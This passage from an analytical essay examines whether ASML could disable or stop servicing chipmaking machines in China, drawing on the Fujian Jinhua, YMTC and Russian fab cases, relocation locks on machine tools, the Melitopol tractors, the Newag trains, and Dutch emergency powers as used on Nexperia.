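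The calculation treats the threatening side as a single party, but Washington would make the decision, while ASML would bear most of the direct financial cost and the Netherlands would probably face Chinese retaliation. If Washington's cost were 20 units instead of 150, the threat to withdraw support would be worth 420 to it. The same threat may be worth nothing to the Netherlands, which has less to gain from slowing China's AI industry. That difference explains much of the quarrel over the bill, even if both governments agree on how well the ban would work.

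### Would a suspected switch speed up China's own machines?

ASML's executives say that pressure of this kind makes China develop replacements sooner. Finance chief Roger Dassen told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up competing Chinese technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Fouquet compares export controls to cutting off food to people in a desert, who will then plant a garden sooner, according to another article on 凤凰网. Both were talking about open restrictions, but a suspected kill switch could have a similar effect.

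The threat of remote disablement probably has little effect on China's lithography research. China has been trying to build advanced lithography machines since long before Bloomberg reported the threat, and the 2019 ban on EUV exports gave it a much stronger reason to continue. The threat may add to China's motivation, but it doesn't make the optics any easier to manufacture.

Suspicion could matter more when a fab chooses which machine to buy. Fabs buy ASML machines partly for their reliability, which the possibility of a foreign shutdown reduces. If a fab manager saw a 10% chance of losing the use of an ASML machine, a Chinese machine with about 10% lower output would be equally attractive, other things being equal. But the Chinese machines probably lag by more than that. 凤凰网 reports that one from Shanghai Micro Electronics entered volume manufacture in 2026, while Chiu wrote in October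 that China's new immersion machines were not yet ready for production. Both may be right, since a company can start producing a machine in volume before it works well enough for a fab to depend on it.

Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that fear of a kill switch has not been decisive. They made much of their $13 billion in DUV purchases after the switch made headlines in May 2024. They were apparently more worried about soon being unable to buy ASML's machines than about ASML turning them off. The headlines were about EUV machines, so some buyers may have thought the news did not apply to them.

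A servicing ban would push fabs towards Chinese machines much harder than a rumoured remote off switch does. A fab that suspects a switch can keep its ASML machines, disconnect them from the network and call an engineer when it needs one. Under a ban, ASML couldn't send anyone, and a slower Chinese machine with a technician nearby might be the better choice.

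## Fabs that lost their toolmakers' support

Nobody knows how China's fabs would cope if ASML stopped servicing their machines, but some fabs have already lost similar support. American toolmakers recalled their staff from two Chinese memory chipmakers, Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and YMTC in 2022. Jinhua's new fab soon stood at least partly idle, while YMTC grew into one of the world's largest makers of storage chips. Since 2022, fabs in Russia have apparently used parts from traders to keep ASML machines from around 2000 running.

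### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua is a state-backed company in Jinjiang, China. It was building a fab to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, with technology and engineers from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. By October 2018 the $5.65 billion plant was nearly complete and had begun trial production, the South China Morning Post reported. A pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month, and the plant was only months from full production of about 60,000, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018).

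On 30 October the United States put Jinhua on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The timing was probably deliberate, since the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), cited as one reason that Jinhua was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity". Within days, American prosecutors charged Jinhua and UMC with conspiring to take trade secrets from Micron, an American memory chipmaker.

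Applied Materials' staff packed up and left on the day of the ban, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML is Dutch, but it also pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Many of Jinhua's employees didn't know the foreign engineers were leaving until they had gone.

The pilot line outlasted them by some months. Jinhua intended to keep producing, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept delivering equipment. In early 2019 the Financial Times, in an article reprinted by Nigeria's BusinessDay, reported that Jinhua would have to stop production by March because, according to two people close to Jinhua and UMC, the fab was running out of imported materials. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent had gone home, some right after the criminal charges and most of the others later,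 on UMC's advice.

The toolmakers seem to have left the pilot line's machines in working order in October, since Jinhua still had production to stop in March. But the line ran short of materials before its machines had much time to wear out, so the case is little evidence of how long a fab's equipment lasts without its makers' support.

TrendForce described Jinhua's plant as partly idle in 2019, according to I-Connect007's *China Embarks Once Again on the Road to DRAM Developmental Independence*. Three years later, Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* cited a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei's engineers were helping to restart production and refitting the fab to make logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. This suggests at least some of the original machines were still in place and usable, though none of these reports tracks individual machines.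 Jinhua could also have sold some or stripped them for parts.

A San Francisco judge cleared Jinhua of the criminal charges in February 2024, more than five years after the blacklisting (Xu, 2024, *Chinese Chipmaker Fujian Jinhua Is Cleared of IP Theft by US Court*). The company has since made DRAM again. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) describes one of its chips, a type that the leading memory makers moved beyond long ago.

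Jinhua's output is probably still small. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports Citrini Research estimates that list no DRAM capacity for Jinhua in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the chip that TechInsights examined, unless Citrini left out a small line or the chip came from a trial run. Citrini expects the first phase of the complex, with room for 60,000 wafers a month, to receive its equipment by the end of 2026. Jinhua was months away from producing that amount in 2018, so the delay is now about eight years.

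### YMTC after October 2022

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Unlike Jinhua, it was already a large producer when American rules issued on 7 October 2022 cut it off from its suppliers. On the same day, the US government added YMTC and 30 other organisations to its Unverified List, a possible first step towards the Entity List, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022).

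NAND chips hold their memory cells in stacked layers, and more layers store more data. From 12 October, American toolmakers needed a licence to supply YMTC with equipment for chips of 128 layers or more. They also needed one to support the machines YMTC already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC) that week or prepared to, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades of YMTC's machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*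 adds that the companies stopped installing new machines, and describes the staff withdrawal as temporary.

Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required", according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam's Revenue* (2022). Lam expected the restrictions on China as a whole to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue the following year.

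YMTC's expansion seems to have suffered more than its existing production. Its second fab was designed for 100,000 wafers a month but reportedly fell to 40,000 or 50,000 because export restrictions delayed deliveries from ASML, Applied Materials and others. This comes from a weak source, a post in the online forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II* that quotes a tweet about a paywalled news article.

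There is better evidence that YMTC recovered. *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* reports that in early 2025 TechInsights took apart a storage drive on sale in China and found a new, more advanced YMTC chip. TechInsights labels the chip "2yyL", which presumably means a layer count in the 200s, far above the 128 at which the American rules applied. YMTC's share of world NAND shipments rose from just over 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 13% in the third, according to Counterpoint Research figures that DIGITIMES took from Nikkei.

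An unnamed source told Jiemian that YMTC's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 exceeded 20 billion yuan, more than double the figure a year earlier (*China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*). Memory prices were rising at the time, so output must have grown less than revenue. The source also said that YMTC had finished building another fab and planned two more.

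Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* puts the combined capacity of YMTC's two older fabs at about 200,000 wafers a month. If that is right, the second fab has since reached the size YMTC originally planned, though the figure may be design capacity rather than actual output. YMTC now wants to become the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027, according to *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026).

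This growth doesn't prove that a fab can manage without any outside support, because YMTC probably never lost all of it. In March 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China. ASML had told only its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. The American toolmakers could also apply for licences to resume some of their work, but it's unclear from public reports whether they obtained any for YMTC.

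YMTC has also replaced some of its suppliers. Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the company plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth NAND fab from Chinese companies, a much larger share than in its existing fabs. But Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC's advanced memory still depends on foreign machines.

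Fouquet may have had YMTC in mind when he said that fabs had kept running without their toolmakers' service, though he named no company. YMTC's experience supports his claim for American toolmakers, but it is poor evidence for what would happen if ASML withdrew its support too, which the MATCH Act is meant to bring about.

### Old ASML machines in Russia

Russian fabs face a broader ban on much older equipment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned sales of electronic equipment to Russia, including spare parts for chipmaking machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*. The ASML machines in Russia that have attracted attention belong to the PAS 5500 series, which dates from the 1990s and 2000s. They are too old to make modern processors but can still make simple chips for household devices and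 weapons.

In September 2024 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported, using Russian customs data, that small importers had obtained parts for such machines at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, or about seven times a month. Many of the deliveries came through Chinese intermediaries, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Some accounts say 170 parts instead of 170 deliveries, and either way the contents are unclear. A delivery could be a box of seals or a replacement lens, so the count doesn't show how well the importers were meeting the fabs' needs.

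ASML said it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years and did not deal with Russian distributors, according to Reuters' *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* (2024). Reuters could not independently verify Trouw's findings, but its description of the market makes them easy to believe. Most PAS 5500 machines are still in use around the world. Owners sometimes sell or refurbish them, and ASML still makes parts for approved owners, so a trader has many places to look for a part that ASML won't supply to Russia.

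Two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government about the report, and the trade and foreign ministers answered on 18 October 2024. In their reply, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024), the ministers neither confirmed nor disputed the number of deliveries. They recognised the general picture of strategic goods still reaching Russia despite the sanctions, but wrote that the available data were not detailed enough to count ASML parts. They declined to disclose how many ASML machines Russia had, because a company's past exports are confidential.

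The ministers also thought the machines mattered less to Russia's war effort than the press coverage suggested. They accepted that the machines might be making chips for weapons, but believed that Russia's arms industry still relied almost entirely on imported components. Arms makers usually certify a weapon with specific components, and copying such a component exactly takes much more than a lithography machine.

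Dutch News' *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024) repeats Trouw's finding that chips in Russian drones shot down over Ukraine were most likely made on an ASML machine. Fabs in many countries use ASML machines, so the chips could have been imported. The finding would be significant if they came from a Russian fab.

Neither the ministers nor the press gave figures for the Russian fabs' output. The best evidence that their ASML machines still worked at the end of 2023, despite the withdrawal of support, is indirect. Importers kept buying parts for almost two years, which they would hardly have done if the machines had been beyond repair.

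Russia's experience is a poor guide to newer machines. An owner of a PAS 5500 can draw on a worldwide stock of old machines, whereas there are few EUV machines, and ASML tracks every one. Immersion DUV machines are in between because they are common, but most of their owners still need them.

### Why an unfinished fab suffers more

A working machine can keep running for a while without its maker's support, but one still being installed may never start. If toolmakers withdraw support, construction of a fab can therefore halt within days, as it did with Jinhua's second line.

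Missing machines also reduce a fab's output more than worn ones do, because every wafer has to pass through every step and the step with the least capacity limits the whole fab. Suppose, as an invented example, that one machine of each kind can handle 5,000 wafers a month, so a fab planned for 60,000 needs twelve of each. If the toolmakers leave when the fab has only one lithography machine, it can make only 5,000 wafers a month, even if all its other equipment is in place. A finished fab that lost the same support could strip two of its twelve lithography machines for parts to keep the other ten working, and still make 50,000.

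Engineers at a new fab also have to find settings for hundreds of steps that together yield enough working chips, and they need the most help from toolmakers and experienced colleagues during this stage. Jinhua lost both kinds of help within a few months. YMTC's engineers had already found settings for their existing products, so they mainly had to keep a known process stable.

YMTC also had sales revenue to pay for spare parts and Chinese equipment, while Jinhua had a multibillion-dollar plant but only a pilot line's output to sell.

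These differences don't explain everything. The American measures against Jinhua blocked practically all exports and technology transfers, so the company lost materials as well as engineers, and the criminal charges frightened away many of its Taiwanese staff. Four years later, YMTC had more Chinese toolmakers to choose from. YMTC's two fabs make a better comparison because they came under the same rules. If the forum post is accurate, the second fab stalled at about half its planned size while the company as a whole kept producing, as one would expect if the stage of construction matters.

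On this evidence, a ban on servicing China's immersion machines would first delay new fabs. It would reduce the output of existing fabs later and less predictably.

### No reported shutdown in the three cases

The accounts of Jinhua, YMTC and the Russian fabs describe a withdrawal of support, in which engineers left and deliveries ended. None of them reports that a toolmaker switched off a machine remotely.

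YMTC's growth also suggests that its American machines did not contain expiring licences that only their makers could renew. If they had, YMTC would probably have lost the use of many of them in the four years since October 2022, unless the toolmakers kept renewing the licences or YMTC found a way around them.

The Russian machines are almost irrelevant to the question of remote shutdown. ASML built many of the PAS 5500s before it began using its current remote network, and a Russian fab under sanctions would have had good reason to disconnect any machine that was online.

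The lack of a reported shutdown is only weak evidence that toolmakers can't disable machines remotely. The American rules required companies to stop supplying and supporting certain customers, but no government is known to have asked them to disable machines those customers already owned. A toolmaker that hoped to return to YMTC once the US eased its restrictions had a strong reason to leave the machines running.

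## Machine tools, tractors and trains locked by their makers

No toolmaker is publicly known to have locked a chipmaking machine after selling it, but similar locks exist on other equipment. Several Japanese and German companies sell metal-cutting machines that stop working when someone moves them. In 2022 looters in Ukraine reportedly could not start the John Deere machinery they had taken from a dealer. In Poland, trains failed to run after a competitor of the manufacturer serviced them, and researchers traced the fault to code in the trains' software.

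### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Computer-controlled machine tools can cut precise metal parts for car engines or missiles, so governments restrict exports of the better ones. But an export licence achieves little if the approved buyer resells the machine. Relocation locks are meant to prevent such resale.

The German-Japanese maker DMG Mori calls its lock Relocation Machine Security. A sensor detects that the machine has been moved and disables it until a DMG Mori technician releases it at the new site, the company says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026). DMG Mori's *Export Control* describes a GPS-based device and two location checks. Export-control staff first register the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the technician who will go there. The technician then takes a location reading on site, which must match the registered coordinates.

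The lock responds to excessive vibration as well as to being moved, according to a warning plate reproduced in JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese makers' association. An earthquake or a knock from a forklift could presumably lock a machine that nobody has stolen. The association tells owners to contact the supplier before they sell, scrap or move a machine, or evacuate it from a disaster. A company that fled an invasion with its machines would need the maker's help to start them again.

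A Taiwanese specification, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), describes two designs for a relocation lock. The hardware version has a motion sensor with backup power, so it keeps recording while the machine is switched off, and it locks the machine after a move beyond a set distance. The software version has no sensor and instead displays a code three to six months after delivery. The owner scans the code with a phone so that the maker's website can check the machine's location. If nobody enters the unlocking number within seven days, the machine locks, even if it has not moved.

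Both designs can lock a machine that has no network connection.

### What the Japanese rules ask for

Japan first encouraged the locks by offering exporters less paperwork. Foreign users of controlled machine tools had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. In November 2009 Japan's trade ministry dropped that requirement for machines with a lock, as long as the machine stayed in the same country and its owner and user did not change.

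In return, the maker had to guarantee that the lock would detect any move off the storey where the machine was first installed. The maker keeps the password but may release it only with the exporter's consent. Before consenting, the exporter must check that the user has kept its promises about what the machine would be used for. The exporter therefore makes this check when the user asks for the password, and no longer relies on the user to ask permission before a move.

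In March 2014 the ministry made the lock compulsory for some sales to dealers' stock in certain regions. A machine-tool committee at CISTEC (2015), a Japanese export-control centre, asked the ministry to exempt seven markets, including Thailand and Taiwan. Members had complained that the lock would make small lathes too expensive to compete. Companies without a local service network had to send someone from Japan just to enter a password. The committee accepted the rule for China and India, where the lock had made such sales possible.

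In a 2021 letter, the makers' association and CISTEC also asked the ministry to stop counting an unauthorised move as a broken promise if the lock had worked. They argued that a machine that cannot cut poses no security risk, and proposed that exporters send photographs of the locked machine as proof. The letter acknowledged that machine tools accounted for nearly all breaches of such promises. It was a lobbying document, but the industry is unlikely to have made the request unless customers kept moving machines without permission and the locks were disabling at least some of them.

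### Machine tools in Russian and Chinese weapons programmes

Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank. DMG Mori made more of them than any other company. About 80% had probably reached Russia before the full-scale invasion of 2022. A relocation lock has no effect on a machine that stays where its maker installed it, so locks could have blocked roughly 280 of the 1,400, plus any older ones that changed owners inside Russia.

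Morozova, Możański and Popovych write in *Arming the Enemy* (2026) that more than 1,400 machines arrived after the invasion began. This is probably the same count that StateWatch describes, and StateWatch's version is more plausible because Russia bought heavily in the years before the war.

Some DMG Mori machines reached Russia later. Morozova and colleagues found customs records of at least 48 deliveries from Türkiye of machines made at the company's Polish factory. One was a 2017 lathe that arrived in November 2024. DMG Mori told Ukrainska Pravda that it has fitted the lock to every machine only since January 2024 and cannot trace older machines that lack it. The lathe may have been one of these, although the company had been introducing the lock gradually for years. A Turkish dealer told an undercover reporter that new DMG Mori machines were hard to supply but not impossible. He blamed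 the requirement to name the final user and did not mention the lock.

Some protections seem to have failed. Militarnyi's *Blood on the Blueprints* reports that Russian buyers have switched off trackers and defeated access codes. Other locks have probably worked without anyone noticing. In 2024 a Russian importer told an undercover reporter that it turned down orders for machines whose location the maker could see. Counting the machines in Russian factories leaves out those that importers refused to bring in, which makes locks look less effective than they are.

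*War Machine* (2024), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, argues that the steady flow of used machines to Russia suggests many have no lock. It urges makers to install locks. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence wants governments to make location locks compulsory.

The case of the Japanese maker Tsugami is harder to interpret. Russian imports of its machines rose from $2–3 million in 2020–2021 to over $60 million in 2024, and almost all were new, according to StateWatch. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* reports that a Japanese investigation found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. Ukraine has traced about 30 to Russia. It is unclear whether these machines had locks. If they did, either the locks failed or the machines are idle.

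There is even less evidence about locks from China. Nikkei analysed more than 900 procurement documents and found that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought many Western machine tools, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*. Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG Mori among the makers. A relocation lock cannot prevent such a purchase if the maker's technician unlocks the machine for a buyer who is hiding what it will be used for.

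DMG Mori stated in *Activities in Russia* (2023) that it too had severed every IT link into Russia, to make it impossible for local operations to continue. But the Russian state took over its factory in Ulyanovsk in February 2024, and the factory resumed making machines for the arms industry that year. Kamil Galeev, an analyst who studies Russian missile production, told IStories in *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) that many makers have real-time access to their machines and often hold back the activation keys. He expected an attack on the software to be a critical moment for Russia's machines, which implies that nobody had yet made a serious one.

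Customers seem to have lost little trust in the makers. Buyers learn about the lock in advance from the warning plates and sales documents, and the complaints in the Japanese letters concern cost and inconvenience. But those letters come from makers, who had little reason to pass on any deeper worries their customers had.

### The Melitopol tractors

On 1 May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol. They took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some of the machinery went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the harvesters would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. The machines' GPS equipment showed where they had gone.

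CNN's account of the lock came from a Ukrainian businessman who knew the dealership and stayed anonymous for his safety. The story is plausible because modern farm machines routinely exchange data with their makers and dealers. It is unclear whether Deere or the dealer sent the command.

A person decided to lock the harvesters, whereas the machine tools locked because they had been moved. The command to lock the harvesters needed a connection, and the looters had apparently left the machines' communications working, perhaps because they didn't know about them.

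The lock prevented at least the first attempt to use the harvesters. The same businessman believed that the looters had found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, and he pointed out that the looters could still make money by selling the machines for parts. Whether the consultants succeeded is not publicly known.

Many readers enjoyed the story, but the writer Cory Doctorow argued a few days later that anyone able to lock a looter's tractor could also lock a farmer's. A hacker who broke into the maker's systems might lock many farmers' tractors at once. American farmers already distrusted Deere because its software made them depend on dealers for repairs, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over that. The dispute over repairs began before the looting, so it doesn't show how much trust Deere lost because of the Melitopol lock.

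### The Newag trains

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in Poland, bought Impuls trains from the manufacturer Newag and hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them. In 2022 the trains would not move after the overhaul, although SPS could find nothing wrong with them.

SPS turned to Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz of Dragon Sector, a Polish team of security researchers. In December 2023 they told a hackers' congress in Hamburg that the trains' software disabled the trains under certain conditions. One version disabled a train that had stood still for several days, as trains do during an overhaul. Another contained the coordinates of rival workshops and disabled a train that had spent at least ten days at one of them. The researchers examined about 30 trains from several railways and found such conditions in most.

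These locks needed no command from outside. They kept trains out of service for months, until the researchers overcame them.

Newag denied ever putting deliberate faults into its software, called the accusation slander by a competitor and suggested that hackers had tampered with the trains. The researchers replied that they had not changed the software. Their account is more convincing, because similar code turned up in trains from several railways, and it is hard to see how or why outsiders would have planted it in all of them.

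Newag sued SPS and the three researchers. At the end of 2024, a year after the talk in Hamburg, the courts had not decided the case, Polish prosecutors were still investigating, and no regulator had penalised Newag.

The Newag affair damaged trust more visibly than the other two cases. Railways that had bought Newag's trains let outsiders search the software for hidden locks, which customers rarely do to a supplier they trust. Machine-tool buyers accept a similar restriction, but the toolmakers announce it and can justify it by export law. The alleged locks on the trains were secret and would have helped only Newag's own repair business.

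### What carries over to lithography machines

A relocation lock is far more useful on a lathe than on a lithography machine. A smuggler can put a lathe on a truck, and any competent workshop can use it on arrival. For the same reason, similar locks appeal to people who want to control AI chips. ASML says its customers cannot relocate an EUV machine without its help, so an army that captured a fab would leave the machines in place and the lock would not trigger, just as it would not have triggered on the machine tools that were already in Russian plants in 2022.

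A thief who defeats the lock on a harvester can find parts and mechanics for it almost anywhere, but an invader who defeated the lock on an EUV machine would still need ASML's parts and expertise. The lock would only have to hold until the machine broke down for lack of support. Immersion DUV machines depend less on their maker, so a lock on one would have to last longer to make much difference.

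The number of machines also matters, because specialists can reuse a method that works on one model. Machine tools and tractors are common enough to create a market for unlocking them. EUV machines are so rare that few outsiders have had a chance to practise. But most of China's immersion machines are the same model, so a method that worked on one would probably work on most of the others. A government would also spend far more on unlocking a fab than a farmer or a railway could spend on their machines.

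The lock apparently surprised the looters in Melitopol. After the headlines of 2024, China would expect such a lock and could disconnect the machines in advance.

Three outsiders found the conditions that locked the Newag trains within months, without the maker's help. ASML's software is probably much larger and harder to read, but TSMC and the Chinese fabs have more engineers and more at stake than those three did. If ASML had hidden a lock in its machines, it could not count on keeping the lock secret, especially after using it once. A Chinese fab that found the lock might also say nothing and prepare a way around it.

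If ASML hid a lock in its machines, its customers could not easily punish it by buying elsewhere. A railway can order its next trains from another manufacturer, but no other company sells EUV machines. ASML's customers could still refuse remote sessions, delay software updates and inspect whatever ASML sends them. That would make the machines harder to maintain and limit the service access that a remote shutdown would probably rely on.

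## Who could lawfully order a shutdown, and how China could respond

Even if ASML can stop a machine that a customer owns, no publicly known Dutch, EU or American rule clearly allows a government to order a shutdown. The Dutch government can block ASML's exports, and in an emergency it can take over property in the Netherlands. But the EUV machines in Taiwan's fabs belong to TSMC, and no known court ruling addresses whether a toolmaker may disable a customer's machine on a government's instructions. ASML's legal position would be strongest if the owner had agreed to the shutdown beforehand.

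### What export rules can and can't do

The EU requires licences to export listed dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, and each member state decides on its own exporters' applications. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required licences for advanced chipmaking machines and for the parts, software and technology specially designed for them. It extended the requirement to older lithography machines in September 2024. Klever (2024), then trade minister, told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* that the requirement also applies to any servicing that involves exporting such parts, software or technology. Klever added that officials assess the goods, the buyer and the stated use each time, so needing a licence does not mean being refused one. The EU also requires licences for technical assistance, such as advice and repairs, but only when it relates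 to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

These rules let the government stop ASML from sending a part or an update, which amounts to withdrawing support. They do not require an exporter to act on goods it has already delivered.

The export rules might even hinder a shutdown. ASML would probably need a licence to send an update that disabled a machine in Taiwan, because the update would be specially designed software leaving the Netherlands. The minister could grant the licence quickly. A short command to software already on the machine might not count as an export.

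The government could also pressure ASML by delaying its other licences until it cooperated. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for, so ASML could challenge the delay in court, though it would be unlikely to do so in the first hours of an invasion.

It would be simpler to set the terms for a shutdown before a machine is delivered. Japan requires relocation locks for some machine tool sales, and a Dutch licence for a new EUV machine could presumably require a remote stop function and the buyer's written consent to its use. No Dutch licence is publicly known to contain such a condition.

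### Dutch emergency powers

The Goods Availability Act is the emergency law that the Netherlands has used on a chip company. As published in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), it allowed a minister to order anyone who owned, held or used goods to leave them unchanged, change them in a specified way, avoid using them up, or maintain them. "Goods" included intangible things, probably including software, and a minister could require action outside the Netherlands. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed risked up to two years in prison, and the state had to compensate people for losses an order caused.

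A minister would face two large obstacles in using the power to order a change to goods for a shutdown, although the power seems to fit. First, a minister may use the Act only to keep goods available, and a shutdown does the opposite. Parliament has since amended the law, but the current wording, quoted in a member's question published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), keeps that purpose and now also refers to preparing for emergencies.

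Second, a minister must address the order to someone who owns, holds or uses the goods, and for a machine in Taiwan that is TSMC. But ASML owns its servers in the Netherlands and the software on them, so a minister might order it to change those. A court could well find that such an order went beyond what the Act allows, but nobody has tested this in court.

Other emergency laws offer little more. *Bevoegdhedenschema 9* (Ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a handbook for Dutch crisis managers, lists a power to requisition property or its use, which the government must first activate by royal decree. That would give the state ASML's computers but not the engineers' knowledge. Another law would let the economics minister order companies to produce, repair or deliver goods, but not to disable a machine, and the relevant articles had not come into force by 2025. If a situation is too urgent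 for a decree, the government can activate emergency powers under unwritten law. Ministers facing an invasion of Taiwan might stretch that principle to order a shutdown and leave the courts to judge them afterwards.

### Contracts, property and computer crime

An owner's consent to a shutdown would remove most of these difficulties, and TSMC could give it in advance in its service contract with ASML. Without such a clause, a shutdown would probably breach ASML's duty to keep the machines running and violate TSMC's property rights. A Dutch order might excuse ASML in a Dutch court, but a court in Taiwan or China would not have to accept that excuse.

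Toolmakers usually sell the machine but only license its software, so ASML might argue that it was entitled to end the licence. Even if it were, it might not have the right to stop a running machine without warning.

A ban on servicing raises a milder version of the same problem. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked the trade minister whether the MATCH Act would force ASML to break its contracts in China. The minister described the bill at length but did not answer the question (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). A month later another member asked about the risk of legal claims, and the minister again gave no direct reply (Sjoerdsma, 2026, a second set of answers with the same title). ASML's liability for disabling a machine is even less clear than its liability for not servicing one.

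Sending the command could also be a crime in the country where the machine is. Taiwan's criminal code punishes people who harm others by interfering with their computers without good cause, though TSMC's consent or an order from Taiwan's government would probably count as good cause. China's criminal law punishes people who disrupt a computer system if the consequences are serious, with more than five years in prison in the worst cases. A Chinese prosecutor would have no reason to accept a Dutch order as a defence, and the police could arrest ASML's staff in China.

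No toolmaker is known to have faced such a prosecution. The closest parallel is the Newag train case, but it concerns alleged sabotage for profit rather than a government's order.

### How the Netherlands used the Act on Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control* (2026). Nexperia processes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then cuts them up and packages and tests the chips in Asia. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to the head of its Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

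On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. He explained in Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025) that Nexperia's chief executive had been moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he owned. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year.

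The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Taylor Wessing notes that the Act does not spell out these powers and seems to leave the minister wide discretion. The 1952 text did let a minister undo anything done in breach of an order, which may be the basis for reversing decisions. Karremans insisted that the state was only supervising Nexperia and had not taken control of it.

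The order relied on the head office's control over its subsidiaries, so the cooperation of Nexperia's board was very important, as Karremans (2025) acknowledged in *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*. On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. The court suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the shares under a trustee. These proceedings were legally separate from the government's order, and the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called them "completely separate", but Karremans told parliament that the state had joined the case and supported the directors, partly because the chief executive's suspension would help the order work.

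China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Slow and uncertain licensing left customers short of chips, and some had to halt production. Carmakers were especially worried because they use Nexperia's chips in large numbers. Karremans had expected the order to be sensitive and had quickly told Beijing that it was not directed against China, but China still imposed the licence requirement.

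On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, saying that China now appeared to be granting export licences. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites, and in December Karremans wrote that the government was keeping the order in reserve.

### Nexperia in 2026

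A year later Nexperia was still divided. The officials appointed by the Enterprise Chamber said that Wingtech now controlled the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech had sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control. In August it announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia in turn is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others.

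On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech says most of these obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. That maximum is roughly 7% of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

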